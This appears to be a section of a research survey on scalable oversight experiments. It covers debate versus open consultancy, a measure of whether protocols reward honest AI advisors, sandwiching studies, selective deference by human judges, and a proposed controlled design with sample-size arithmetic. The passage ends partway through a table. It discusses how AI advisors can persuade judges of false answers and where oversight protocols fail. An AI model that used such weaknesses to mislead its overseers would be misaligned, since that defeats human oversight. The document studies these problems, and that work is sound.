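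On the hidden-text questions, the AI judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. On the other questions, the strongest judge was about as accurate with either method, and the weaker judges were less accurate with debate. But judges were much more likely to notice in a debate when the advisor had chosen the wrong answer, though they also rejected more right answers. Kenton and colleagues think noticing wrong answers matters more, because a judge that rewards wrong answers during training will reinforce the model's mistakes.

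In the conference version of the paper, Kenton and colleagues say that judges in open consultancy were equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong. If the advisor is usually right, rejecting answers this indiscriminately can only lower accuracy. Suppose a judge accepts a random 80% of answers from a consultant that is right 84% of the time. The judge will be right 0.84 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 0.2 = 70.4% of the time, almost 14 points less than by accepting every answer. An oversight method can therefore beat open consultancy and still be less accurate than simple deference.

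Elasky and colleagues found that debate improved on open consultancy for three of five pairs of AI models. For one of those three, on programming problems, they found that a second independent consultant didn't close the gap, so the critic contributed more than extra computing time. But in all three pairs, the judge's score after reading the critic was within three points of the critic's own score, so copying the critic's verdict would have worked about as well.

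*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) deals with this problem by reporting each consultant's own accuracy next to the judges' results, so readers can see whether a judge would have done better by deferring to one of the consultants. Its judges are also all AI models.

### Measuring whether honesty pays

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues don't think open consultancy solves the problem. Today's models mostly choose true answers, and an experiment that relies on this might say little about future models that don't. They propose measuring whether the protocol gives the advisor a reason to tell the truth:

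agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after an advisor argues for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after an advisor argues for it. If the values are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29 with natural logarithms. A positive value means an advisor whose goal is to be believed does better by arguing for the true answer.

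The two probabilities don't have to add up to one, because the judge assigns them in different situations. The judge might give the true answer 0.8 after hearing an argument for it, and give the false answer 0.6 after hearing only an argument for the false one. In simultaneous debate between identical advisors, the probabilities do add up to one, because the judge reads the same transcript whichever advisor is being scored.

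These invented values show how the measure treats different protocols:

| Protocol | p(true) | p(false) | Agent score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTrust | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Consultancy | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.29 |
| No advisor | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.41 |
| Simultaneous debate | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.10 |

OpenTrust scores zero because a lying advisor does as well as an honest one. Consultancy can score lower than having no advisor if the consultant makes false answers easier to believe.

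The measure also makes Roger's assumption testable, since his method needs the difference to be positive. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues model an advisor that chooses the true answer with probability e^(ASD/β) / (1 + e^(ASD/β)), where ASD is the agent score difference and a lower temperature β means a stronger response to the incentive. With a difference of 0.29, an advisor with β = 1 would tell the truth only 57% of the time, while one with β = 0.1 would do so 95% of the time.

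In Rahman and colleagues' experiment on COVID-19 claims, d′ rose slightly during the consultancies, but the agent score difference fell from 0.46 to 0.29 if we treat the shares of right and wrong consultants that judges agreed with as probabilities. Judges had become so much more willing to agree with any consultant that lying was more effective than before. This is a problem for a developer who uses the judges' verdicts as a training signal.

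The logarithm also exaggerates differences between low probabilities. A judge who gives true answers a probability of 0.3 and false ones 0.15 believes neither advisor, yet produces a difference of 0.69, more than twice that of the judge who gives 0.8 and 0.6. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a version based on squared errors (Brier scores) for their results, mainly to avoid infinite values. Their formula simplifies to 2 × [p(true) − p(false)], which reverses the order of these two judges, scoring them 0.3 and 0.4.

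They tried the measure on 100 grade-school maths problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the only judge. The advisors were versions of Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, some with a calculator the judge lacked. Debate gave honest advisors the largest advantage. Consultancy did significantly worse than having no advisor, and also worse than showing the judge a single argument without letting it ask questions. They suspect the conversation itself made the judge easier to manipulate.

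The test was small and presented as a demonstration. GPT-4o-mini could presumably solve many of the problems alone, so the no-advisor baseline is unusually hard to beat. The measure removes the assumption that models will choose the truth, but like assigned consultancy, it depends on models lying well when told to, since bad liars would make p(false) too low.

### Tests with human judges

In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model as the consultant. The two protocols they tested themselves had no overall advantage. As of early December 2026, there still appears to be no such result. Rahman and colleagues and the October 2026 experiments used human judges but assigned the consultant a side to argue. Elasky and colleagues let the advisor choose its side, but their judges were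 AIs.

The closest result comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). The Google DeepMind team built an AI fact-checker that searched the web and rated sentences from Gemini's answers as accurate or inaccurate. On 1,918 sentences, it was right 87.7% of the time. Individual people working without it were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority votes were right 80.6% of the time.

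Jain and colleagues then divided the work, accepting the AI's rating whenever its confidence was above 62% and sending the other 280 sentences to people. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for majority votes. The combination scored 89.3%, or 91.3% when people could also see the AI's search results and selected quotations without its verdict. Dividing the work this way beat deferring to the AI, whereas giving people the AI's help without dividing the work did not.

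They also compared different kinds of help on the 280 sentences. Individual people were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% with the search results and quotations. Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict as well comes closest to open consultancy, although nobody had told the AI to be persuasive. People with this help did better than unaided people when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and they did not do significantly better overall. The quotations alone helped significantly more than the AI's verdict and confidence score (p = 0.043). Among results with human judges, this comes closest to showing that a method outperforms open consultancy, but it is one of several comparisons, and the AI's verdict was shown without an argument.

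Practice may also explain part of the 91.3%, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round with more experienced raters, the combination scored 90.3% even when the raters had no help, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, which probably inflates the result a little.

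Even at its best, the method had people check only 15% of the sentences and deferred to the AI on the rest. Based on the published rates, the AI made about 236 mistakes. About 125 of them were in ratings it was confident about, which no person checked.

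## Sandwiching experiments and the question of deference

Jain and colleagues used a confidence score to decide which sentences to leave to the AI. In sandwiching experiments, participants make that choice themselves on every question, and the results rarely show how they made it. They might question the model until they find its mistakes, or they might answer the questions they know and copy the model on the rest, a strategy known as selective deference. Either approach can make the pair more accurate than the person or the model alone.

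### The first sandwiching experiment

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues hired ten people through a data-labelling company and assigned five to each of two sets of multiple-choice questions. The first set came from MMLU, a benchmark that draws largely on practice exams in subjects such as law and sociology. The second came from QuALITY, which asks about short stories of around 5,000 words. Participants could ask a language model anything, and could reset the conversation to clear its earlier answers from memory. They had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story, but the model had the full text.

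The model was an early 52-billion-parameter chat assistant from the AI company Anthropic. Each person answered 100 questions with its help and then 100 different ones without it.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at step-by-step reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
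| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The figures for people cover only four participants per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded the fifth participant in each group, who scored 84% on MMLU or 89% on QuALITY without help, because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model. They acknowledge that excluding them makes it harder to observe cases where the model fails to help.

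Participants' notes describe some checking of the model's answers. On QuALITY, they asked the model for quotations and searched the story for them. On MMLU, they asked about each option separately, resetting the conversation in between, to see whether the model contradicted itself. They also learned to trust its facts and distrust its arithmetic. This rule is useful, but a person can follow it without finding a mistake in any particular answer. Seeing the correct answer after every question also made such rules easier to learn, and no real overseer could count on that feedback.

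The participants also became too confident. With the model's help, their average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%, which was higher than their accuracy. When the researchers combined the four participants' answers, weighting them by confidence, 84 of the combined answers reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those were right.

### How much can selective deference explain?

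The MMLU results allow a rough test of how far selective deference could go.

Suppose someone knows the answers to 43 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the other 57. About 14 of the guesses will be right, for a total of 57, which matches the participants' unaided score. If they instead copy the model's answers on those 57 questions, and the model gets 57.2% of them right, they gain about 33 correct answers, for a total of 76. This is close to the 75.4% that participants scored with the model's help.

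The person in this example beats both the model and their own unaided score by about 18 points, but has not detected a single error. They ignored the model on 43 questions and accepted about 24 wrong answers from it on the rest. In general, if a person knows a share k of the answers and the model is right with probability q, then:

accuracy = k + (1 − k)q

gain over the model alone = k(1 − q)

The close match doesn't prove that participants worked this way. The calculation assumes that they could tell which answers they knew, and that the model did as well on the questions they didn't know as on the rest. If it got only 45% of those right, selective deference would give 69%, leaving a gap of about six or seven points that checking could explain. On QuALITY, selective deference gives 72% with the model's direct answers, about five points less than participants scored. Checking quotations may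 have helped, but with only 100 questions the difference could also be chance.

Two extra groups would have made the results much clearer. One could have seen only the model's chosen answer, with no conversation. If that group had also scored about 75%, the conversation would have added nothing. The other could have used an assistant that argued for a random option. People who deferred to it only when they didn't know the answer would have scored 57%, the same as working alone. A lower score would have shown that people were giving up answers they knew, and a higher score would have shown that they could rule out some bad suggestions.

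### Longer conversations and wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of selective deference in the original transcripts and in data from a replication. The table shows the average number of messages participants sent per question.

| Dataset | Messages when the final answer was right | Messages when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original | 4.52 | 5.60 |
| MMLU, replication | 3.61 | 5.80 |
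| QuALITY, original | 4.53 | 4.54 |
| QuALITY, replication | 4.35 | 4.59 |

Both MMLU differences are statistically significant, but neither QuALITY difference is. MMLU participants were also less likely to answer correctly if they sent more than one message or reset the conversation. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered quickly when they knew the answer and otherwise talked to the model and deferred to it.

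The pattern fits that account, but question difficulty could also produce it. Even people who check carefully will ask more about hard questions and still get more of them wrong.

Selective deference in its simplest form also predicts very short conversations, because participants who know the answer need no messages and those who defer need only one. Participants averaged four or five messages even when they were right, so they did more than ask for an answer and copy it. They may still have deferred after questioning the model at length.

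The existing data could settle part of this. All the participants in a group answered the same questions, so researchers could compare those who had long conversations about a question with those who had short ones. This would control for the question's difficulty, but not for what each person already knew. For that, they would need each participant's answer from before the conversation, as in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

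The lack of a pattern on QuALITY is also ambiguous. Participants hadn't read the stories, so they had less prior knowledge, and they could check the model's claims against the text. But the five-minute limit prevented very long conversations about hard questions, which could have hidden a pattern like the one on MMLU.

### Study 1: questions that people couldn't answer alone

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which selective deference should help very little. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four questions with two possible answers each, one question each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a probability for each answer, talked to GPT-3.5, and gave their probabilities again. They spent about seven minutes on each question.

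The researchers had already asked a model each question directly and recorded its guess. Every participant got three questions where the guess was right and one where it was wrong. Participants knew the assistant was usually but not always right.

Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by adopting the model's guess every time. Selective deference would have given about 78%, since a person who scores 55% on two-answer questions knows about 10% of the answers. (The paper names GPT-4 in one place as the model that scored 75%, though most of the description points to GPT-3.5. If the guesses came from GPT-4, 75% is a less suitable benchmark for people who talked to GPT-3.5.)

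Participants moved toward the model's guess whether it was right or wrong, but they moved further when it was right. The average shift was 1.51 in log-odds for right guesses and 0.80 for wrong ones. With these shifts, someone who started at 50% would end up giving the model's guess a probability of 82% if it was right and 69% if it was wrong.

This looks like modest error detection, but some of it came from the assistant changing its own mind. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations in which the guess was wrong and the participant ended up right:

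| What happened | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Participant found contradictions, pieced together the answer by probing, or both | 40 |
| Assistant supported the right answer this time | 20 |
| Participant learned nothing useful | 6 |
| Participant apparently chose the opposite of what they meant | 4 |
| Participant already knew the answer | 1 |
| Participant used an outside source, against the rules | 1 |

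Probing led to the right answer in 21% of the 192 conversations about wrong guesses. Participants rejected the wrong guess in 72 of these conversations (37.5%). The overall accuracy implies that they also rejected about 18% of right guesses, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. If they started at 55% accuracy on both kinds of question, d′ was already about 0.25 before they talked to the assistant.

Nobody classified the roughly 100 conversations in which people rejected a correct guess. Some of those people may have found contradictions too. A model can contradict itself while defending a correct answer, so someone who treats every contradiction as a sign of error will also reject good advice.

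The most effective questioning may have worked by improving the assistant's reasoning. Recchia and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 one conversation from each participant and told it to imitate that person's strategy on new questions, where it normally scored 75%. It scored highest, at 84.9%, when imitating someone who had talked to the assistant at unusual length. They think this strategy worked much like telling the model to reason step by step, by giving it more opportunity to correct itself. Such questioning is useful, but it wouldn't protect anyone from a model that is consistently wrong or deliberately deceptive.

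The wrong guesses may also have fallen on harder questions. Having the assistant back a randomly chosen answer would have removed that difference.

### Arguments for both answers

Half of the participants in Study 1 also read an AI-written argument for each answer before the conversation, which is close to a one-round debate. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the arguments did not significantly increase how much accuracy rose over the conversation.

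In an unplanned analysis, people who read both arguments were significantly more accurate on questions where the model's guess was wrong (p < 0.001), and they showed no matching loss when the guess was right. The guess was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so a 16-point gain on those alone would produce the four-point difference overall.

People who read both arguments moved less toward the model's guess (1.07 in log-odds, compared with 1.60), with no clear sign that this depended on whether the guess was right. The arguments may therefore have made people more cautious in general, which would be a change in criterion (c) more than in sensitivity (d′). A sham version could test this by showing an equally long but empty argument for each answer. If the sham helped just as much, the benefit would come from reminding people that the other answer might be right.

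### Study 2: twenty minutes of research

Study 2 gave participants time and internet access, whereas those in Study 1 had little time and couldn't look anything up. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to each answer 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. For each question, participants gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final probability. GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly.

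Half of the participants also saw six AI-written questions to guide their research. Another ten people, recruited separately, did the research without seeing any AI answers.

| Group | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer | 53 (approximately) | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4's answer and research questions | 53 (approximately) | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| No AI | 10 | 0.73 | 0.12 |

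The averages alone don't show how people used GPT-4. Someone who always accepts its answer scores 0.75, someone who ignores it and does their own research scores about 0.73, and someone who can't tell which source to believe when the two disagree scores about 0.74.

The spread of scores is more informative. Among people who saw only GPT-4's answer, the standard deviation was about two questions out of 48, compared with almost six in the group without AI. If everyone had accepted every answer, they would all have scored 36. The narrow spread around that score suggests that most people ended up agreeing with GPT-4 on most questions.

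This may have held back the best researchers. Two of the ten people without AI scored about 0.90 and 0.88, higher than all 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers. If the AI made no difference, the top two scores would both come from such a small group less than 1% of the time. But two others in the group scored only 0.50 and 0.58, so GPT-4 may also have helped weaker researchers. These comparisons are tentative because assignment to this group was not random, and the pattern emerged only after the results were in.

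The research questions didn't help. People who received them moved less toward GPT-4's answer when it was right, but just as far when it was wrong. One reason may be that many of the research questions were poor. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert in a helpful direction.

### Confidence in wrong answers rose after research

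Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers on average, including the wrong ones, even though it should have given them a chance to discover GPT-4's mistakes. This also happened in the second wave of the study, which offered a $15 bonus for correct answers. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what people already believe.

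A person can reason correctly and still become more confident in a wrong answer. A wrong answer can include many true statements, so confirming one of them is only weak evidence that the answer is right. In a hypothetical example, a person is 75% sure of an AI's answer and checks one claim behind it. Claims like this hold up 95% of the time when the answer is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong. The person should become 78% sure if the claim holds up and drop to 43% if it doesn't.

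But across many wrong answers, average confidence should fall. In this example, the claim holds up for 80% of wrong answers and fails for the other 20%, so average confidence should be 0.8 × 78% + 0.2 × 43%, or about 71%. The rise that Recchia and colleagues observed suggests something went wrong. People may have checked only claims that were likely to hold up, given too much weight to the ones that did, or explained away the ones that didn't.

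They may also have found misleading sources. GPT-4 was trained on much of the same internet that participants searched, so they could have found the same misconceptions that led to its wrong answers. Only 12 questions had wrong answers, so a few with misleading sources could affect the average. If the ten people who worked without AI also became confident in the same wrong answers, GPT-4's influence would be a less likely explanation, but the paper gives only that group's overall accuracy.

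A stronger test would randomize which answer the AI argues for on each question, so that some people research the question after reading a case for A and others after reading a case for B. If both groups became more confident in the answer they were shown, misleading sources couldn't explain it, because everyone had access to the same sources.

Confirmation bias could also affect overseers who never see the model's answer. Recchia and colleagues describe an implicit consultancy effect, in which evaluators are swayed by what they expect the model to say. For example, someone checking whether a model is telling the truth about its goals may already expect it to say it is trustworthy, and be inclined to believe it because it has been right about so much else.

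### Stronger models leave people less to add

The gain from selective deference shrinks as models improve. Someone who knows 43% of the answers can add 18 points to a model that is right 57.2% of the time. The same person can add only about four points to a model that is right 90% of the time, and less than one point at 98%. Even these figures are probably too high, because they are correct only if the stronger model is wrong as often on the questions people know as on those they don't.

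In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) gave MMLU questions to people working with either Llama-3.1-8b or a stronger model, GPT-4o. The figures below are for participants who answered each question alone before talking to the model. The last column is calculated with the selective deference formula.

| Subject and model | Person alone | Model alone | Person with model | Selective deference |
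|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, Llama | 46% | 62% | 73% | 73% |
| Physics, GPT-4o | 55% | 97% | 84% | 98% |
| High-school maths, Llama | 45% | 64% | 64% | 74% |
| High-school maths, GPT-4o | 41% | 85% | 73% | 88% |

In physics, people with the weaker model scored higher than either they or the model did alone, as in Bowman and colleagues' experiment, although their lead over the model could be due to chance (p = 0.07). People with GPT-4o scored even higher, but still well below GPT-4o alone.

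Participants scored lower than GPT-4o did alone mainly because the model often didn't give them the right answer, not because they were too sceptical of it. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer to a question GPT-4o always got right alone. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of them. In the others, it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the person had left out important information or asked a different question. The interface probably made this more common by preventing people from copying and pasting the question. These participants therefore couldn't have matched GPT-4o's score by deferring to it.

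With AI support, participants corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. In a pilot, 63 of 66 corrected answers matched the AI's answer. The AI therefore usually supplied or supported the right answer, but this doesn't show whether participants checked it before accepting it.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested more capable models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Their study measured how much AI helps novices with biology that could be misused, but it has the main parts of a sandwiching experiment: novices, capable models and expert scores for comparison. Novices with AI were more accurate than experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The experts could search the internet but had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices sometimes had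 much longer.

The models alone often beat the novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49%, novices with AI scored 25%, and experts scored 33%. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, where novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. But Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on that test early because a few participants had found its questions online. Only ten people took the written tests, so individual differences could also have affected the results considerably.

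About 83% of participants with AI tried to verify what the models told them, yet those who deferred more tended to do better. We would expect this when the models know much more than their users. Zhang and colleagues recorded participants' best guesses at regular intervals, so they could look for cases where someone had the right answer and then abandoned it.

They say they couldn't blind participants because no placebo for a language model exists. A perfect placebo may not exist, but researchers could secretly give some participants a much weaker model through the same interface. If those participants deferred as often as the others, their deference would depend more on the interface or their expectations than on the quality of the answers.

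The sandwiching design relies on experts to judge the result, so a model that outperforms them no longer fits it. Researchers can still use questions with known answers, or choose tasks that require information the model can only get from people. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) takes the second approach. It has non-experts guide a model as it writes software requirements, then compares the result with what expert supervision achieves. Even a more capable model would need this guidance, because the requirements depend on what the user wants. To test for deference here, researchers could plant a feature that contradicts one of the user's requests and check whether the user notices it before approving the document.

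## A full set of controls and what it would show about current evidence

Most of the experiments described so far lack at least one control that would help explain their results, and the missing control varies by study. A single experiment with five groups (arms) could fill most of these gaps. It would use questions with two possible answers, as most of the debate experiments did, and an AI that is right 75% of the time.

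### Five groups

The experimenter assigns people to groups at random. Everyone answers a question, says how likely that answer is to be right, and then answers again. The groups differ only in what they see between the two answers:

- The no-advice group sees nothing new.
- The placebo group sees a notice that an AI is assisting with the question, but gets no answer or information from it.
- The random-answer group sees an answer picked by coin flip, with a label saying that it is the AI's and no argument.
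- The assigned-side group sees the AI's argument for an answer picked by coin flip.
- The real-AI group sees the AI's argument for the answer it chose itself.

Comparing each group with the one before it rules out one explanation at a time. First answers show what people already knew, and any improvement in the no-advice group comes from thinking again. If the placebo group improves more than that, the belief that an AI is involved probably helped. The random-answer group also has advice to follow, and people in it who end up agreeing with that advice much more than half the time are deferring.

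When an AI argues for an assigned side, that side is right 50% of the time, no more often than a random answer. If the argument makes people more accurate, they have learned something from it or from the evidence in it. When the AI chooses its own side, its accuracy rises to 75%, and people could benefit from that as easily by deferring to the AI as by judging its argument well.

The last three groups should get the same instructions, for example that the AI is sometimes wrong. If only the assigned-side group were told that its advisor was right half the time, it would have a reason to be more sceptical, and the comparison would no longer isolate the effect of the argument. All participants would need a full explanation afterwards.

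AI models often produce weak arguments for answers they wouldn't have given. To check for this, researchers can ask the AI each question beforehand and sort the arguments for wrong answers in the assigned-side group by whether the AI gave the same answer itself. If people mostly catch the arguments for answers the AI wouldn't have given, their score overstates how well they would catch the mistakes it makes when no side is assigned. This check is imperfect because those mistakes probably fall on harder questions.

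Asking participants for an answer before they see the AI's advice also affects the results. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. Researchers could measure this effect by asking a random half of each group for a final answer only.

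### Does the placebo group matter?

The placebo group might help explain a result in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), even though sham systems that gave no answers barely changed performance in earlier experiments. In the study, 228 US critical care physicians chose treatments for complicated cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each physician saw AI advice on all but one randomly chosen case, and a panel of five experts had already rated every possible treatment.

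Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment made an optimal choice 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for physicians without advice. The difference wasn't quite significant (p = 0.077), but it is striking because always following the recommendations would have produced an optimal choice only 31.8% of the time.

Sivaraman and colleagues think that physicians adapted weak recommendations into better plans. When the advice was poor, physicians chose a treatment one step away from it 38.8% of the time, while physicians without advice chose those treatments 25.5% of the time (p = 0.09). A few participants also wrote that the AI made them think harder. One wrote, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision."

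If that feeling caused the improvement, a notice with no recommendation might have worked as well. If any concrete suggestion prompts physicians to reconsider, recommending a randomly chosen treatment might have worked too. The five-group design would test both possibilities.

A sixth group could see the real AI's answer without its argument. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) uses this comparison in an experiment on pension investments. All participants see an AI's recommended portfolio, but only some see its explanation, which separates the effect of the recommendation from that of the explanation.

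### What three kinds of judge would score

The table shows the expected accuracy of three idealised judges. Each scores 55% without help, as participants did in Study 1 by Recchia and colleagues.

| Judge | No advice | Placebo | Random answer | Assigned side | Real AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores all advice | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Always adopts the AI's answer | 55% | 55% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
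| Judges arguments correctly 80% of the time | 55% | 55% | 55% | 80% | 80% |

The judge who evaluates arguments accepts 80% of right advice and rejects 80% of wrong advice, so their score doesn't depend on how often the AI is right. A random answer comes with no argument, so this judge can use only their own knowledge.

In the real-AI group, a person who never reads an argument scores only five points lower than one who evaluates arguments well. Assigning sides widens the gap to 30 points. The real-AI group is still necessary because it includes the mistakes the AI actually makes, and people may be worse at catching those.

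Selective deference, or copying the AI only when unsure, is even harder to recognise with the real AI, because it would raise a score from 55% to 77.5%. When the AI is assigned a side, the same strategy leaves the score at 55%.

Real people will rarely match any of these judges. In Study 1, participants rejected about 37.5% of the model's wrong guesses and accepted about 82% of its right ones. If they accepted and rejected assigned-side arguments at the same rates, they would score about 60%, only five points more than they scored alone.

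Accuracy is also a poor measure of deference in the random-answer group. If people adopt a random answer in 30% of the cases where they disagree with it, their accuracy falls only from 55% to 53.5%, but their agreement with the random answers rises from 50% to 65%. Researchers should therefore measure how often this group agrees with the random answers, and compare that with how often the no-advice group agrees with random answers it never sees.

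### How many judgments each comparison needs

Suppose researchers compare two ways of presenting advice, one expected to give an accuracy of p1 and the other p2. The number of independent judgments they need for each is about:

n = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

This gives them 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, at the usual 5% significance level.

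| What the comparison separates | Accuracy | Judgments per group |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating arguments from always deferring, real AI | 80% and 75% | 1,090 |
| Evaluating arguments from selective deference, real AI | 80% and 77.5% | 4,200 |
| Evaluating arguments from always deferring, assigned side | 80% and 50% | 36 |
| Evaluating arguments from selective deference, assigned side | 80% and 55% | 52 |
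| Study 1's modest error detection from always deferring, assigned side | 60% and 50% | 385 |

Assigning sides reduces the sample for the main comparison from about 1,090 to 36. The last row is a more realistic guide, since few people judge arguments correctly 80% of the time. Testing four comparisons at a correspondingly stricter significance level requires about 40% more judgments for each. Researchers can avoid this by naming one main comparison in advance.

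Comparing one group with the deference baseline takes fewer judgments, because researchers can calculate the baseline exactly from the answer key. They would need about 560 judgments to distinguish 80% accuracy from a baseline of 75%, and about 20 to distinguish it from a baseline of 50%.

Small differences between real and placebo explanations are particularly hard to detect. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), AI judges were right 45.0% of the time without an explanation, 47.9% with a real one and 45.8% with a placebo. If the 240 judgments for each kind of explanation were independent, the experiment could reliably detect only a gap of at least about 13 points. Detecting the observed 2.1-point gap would take almost 9,000 judgments for each kind. The result therefore doesn't show that the real explanations were useless.

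Rare cases also increase the sample size a trial needs. In IDEAL, the trial of real and sham aneurysm detectors, Shi and colleagues expected the real model to raise radiologists' sensitivity from 65% to 75%. The formula above gives about 326 patients with an aneurysm in each group. Only 12% of patients were likely to have one, so each group would need about 2,700 scans. The full plan, which also allows for a second main outcome and for dropouts, has 6,450 patients. A very accurate AI causes the same problem in an oversight experiment because its errors are rare.

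### Why repeated judgments count for less

The formula assumes that judgments are independent, but one person's answers share that person's knowledge, effort and willingness to defer. Twenty answers from one person therefore reveal less about people in general than one answer from each of 20 people. If everyone answers m questions, and ρ is the correlation between two judgments by the same person, researchers have to multiply the number of judgments by:

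1 + (m − 1)ρ

Study 2 by Recchia and colleagues allows a rough estimate of ρ. The scores of the ten people who researched 48 questions without AI had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. If they had all been equally capable, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 6.4 points. The extra variation implies that ρ was about 0.05, though ten people are too few for a precise estimate.

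| Questions per person | People per group to tell 80% from 75% | People per group to tell 80% from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,090 | 36 |
| 4 | 314 | 11 |
| 20 | 107 | 4 |
| 48 | 77 | 3 |

Even a small correlation matters when people answer many questions. With 48 questions each, it more than triples the total number of judgments researchers need. However many questions they ask, they can't tell 80% from 75% with fewer than about 55 people per group. The smallest numbers in the last column are unsafe in practice, because one unusual person in a group of three could determine the result.

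A similar problem arises when everyone answers the same questions. In Study 2, people's confidence in the right answer varied much more between questions (a standard deviation of 0.85 in log-odds, estimated with a statistical model) than between people (0.29). GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 questions. Recruiting another thousand participants would show precisely how people respond to those 12 mistakes, but not how they would respond to others. Researchers who can collect more data should usually write more questions first.

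Repeated judgments are more useful when each person experiences several conditions, because differences in general ability then cancel out. Sivaraman and colleagues did this by withholding advice on one case per physician. This design is riskier with random advice, which can change how people treat later advice.

### What published experiments are missing

The tables below list what each study compared, the main explanation it leaves open and the easiest way to test that explanation. The first covers experiments on advice and medical AI.

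One of these is *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026), a trial in which 101 US physicians wrote treatment plans for cases that other doctors had referred to specialists. Each physician did two cases without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resources they liked. Access to AI improved their plans, but they often left out its useful suggestions and scored lower than many AI systems working alone.

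Wu and colleagues calculate that adding the omitted suggestions would have made the combined plans better than either the physicians' or the AI's. But they used experts' ratings to identify which suggestions were worth adding. A physician at work would have to tell the good suggestions from the harmful ones without those ratings.

| Study and one result | What it compared | Explanation still open | Cheapest addition |
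|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues: accuracy rose from 71% to 83% | Physicians alone, then with CORA | Thinking again | A group that answers twice without CORA |
| Schemmer and colleagues: switches to right advice rose from 30% to 39% of disagreements with highlighting | AI answers with and without highlighted words | Closer reading of any marked-up text | Random highlighting |
| Kosch and colleagues: a sham AI changed puzzle scores by less than a point | Sham AI and no AI | Whether people would follow a sham that gave answers | Random answers labelled as the AI's |
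| Vodrahalli and colleagues: an AI label added 4.7 points when people dated paintings | The same advice with human and AI labels | More deference to advice that was mostly right | Random answers with both labels |
| Shi and colleagues, IDEAL: no results yet | Sham AI and real AI | Harm that both models cause | Scans read without AI |
| The Lahore trial: flawed advice lowered reasoning scores by 14 points | Normal and flawed AI advice | Loss of good advice instead of harm from bad advice | A group without AI |
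| Jabbour and colleagues: a biased model lowered accuracy by 11 points | No AI, a standard model and a biased model | Practice or tiredness, since the cases without AI came first | Cases in random order |
| Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*: moderately experienced readers were right 81% of the time with right suggestions and 25% with wrong ones | Right and wrong suggestions | Harder mammograms, or loss of good advice | The same mammograms without suggestions |
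| Sivaraman and colleagues: 56% of choices were optimal with a recommendation and 47% without | No advice and three kinds of AI advice | A general prompt to think harder | A placebo notice |
| Wu and colleagues: AI access improved treatment plans | No AI, GPT-5.4 and any resource | Whether physicians would reject harmful suggestions | Planted errors in some replies |

The earlier experiment in *Development and Validation of a Sham AI Model* already fills IDEAL's gap for readings outside live care. IDEAL may not report for some time, since its completion date is 31 December 2026 according to BiotechHunter's *IDEAL Study*, a copy of the registry record.

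The Lahore researchers' follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, included 72 physicians but, like their first trial, had no group without AI.

The second table covers debate, sandwiching and related experiments.

| Study and one result | What it compared | Explanation still open | Cheapest addition |
|---|---|---|---|
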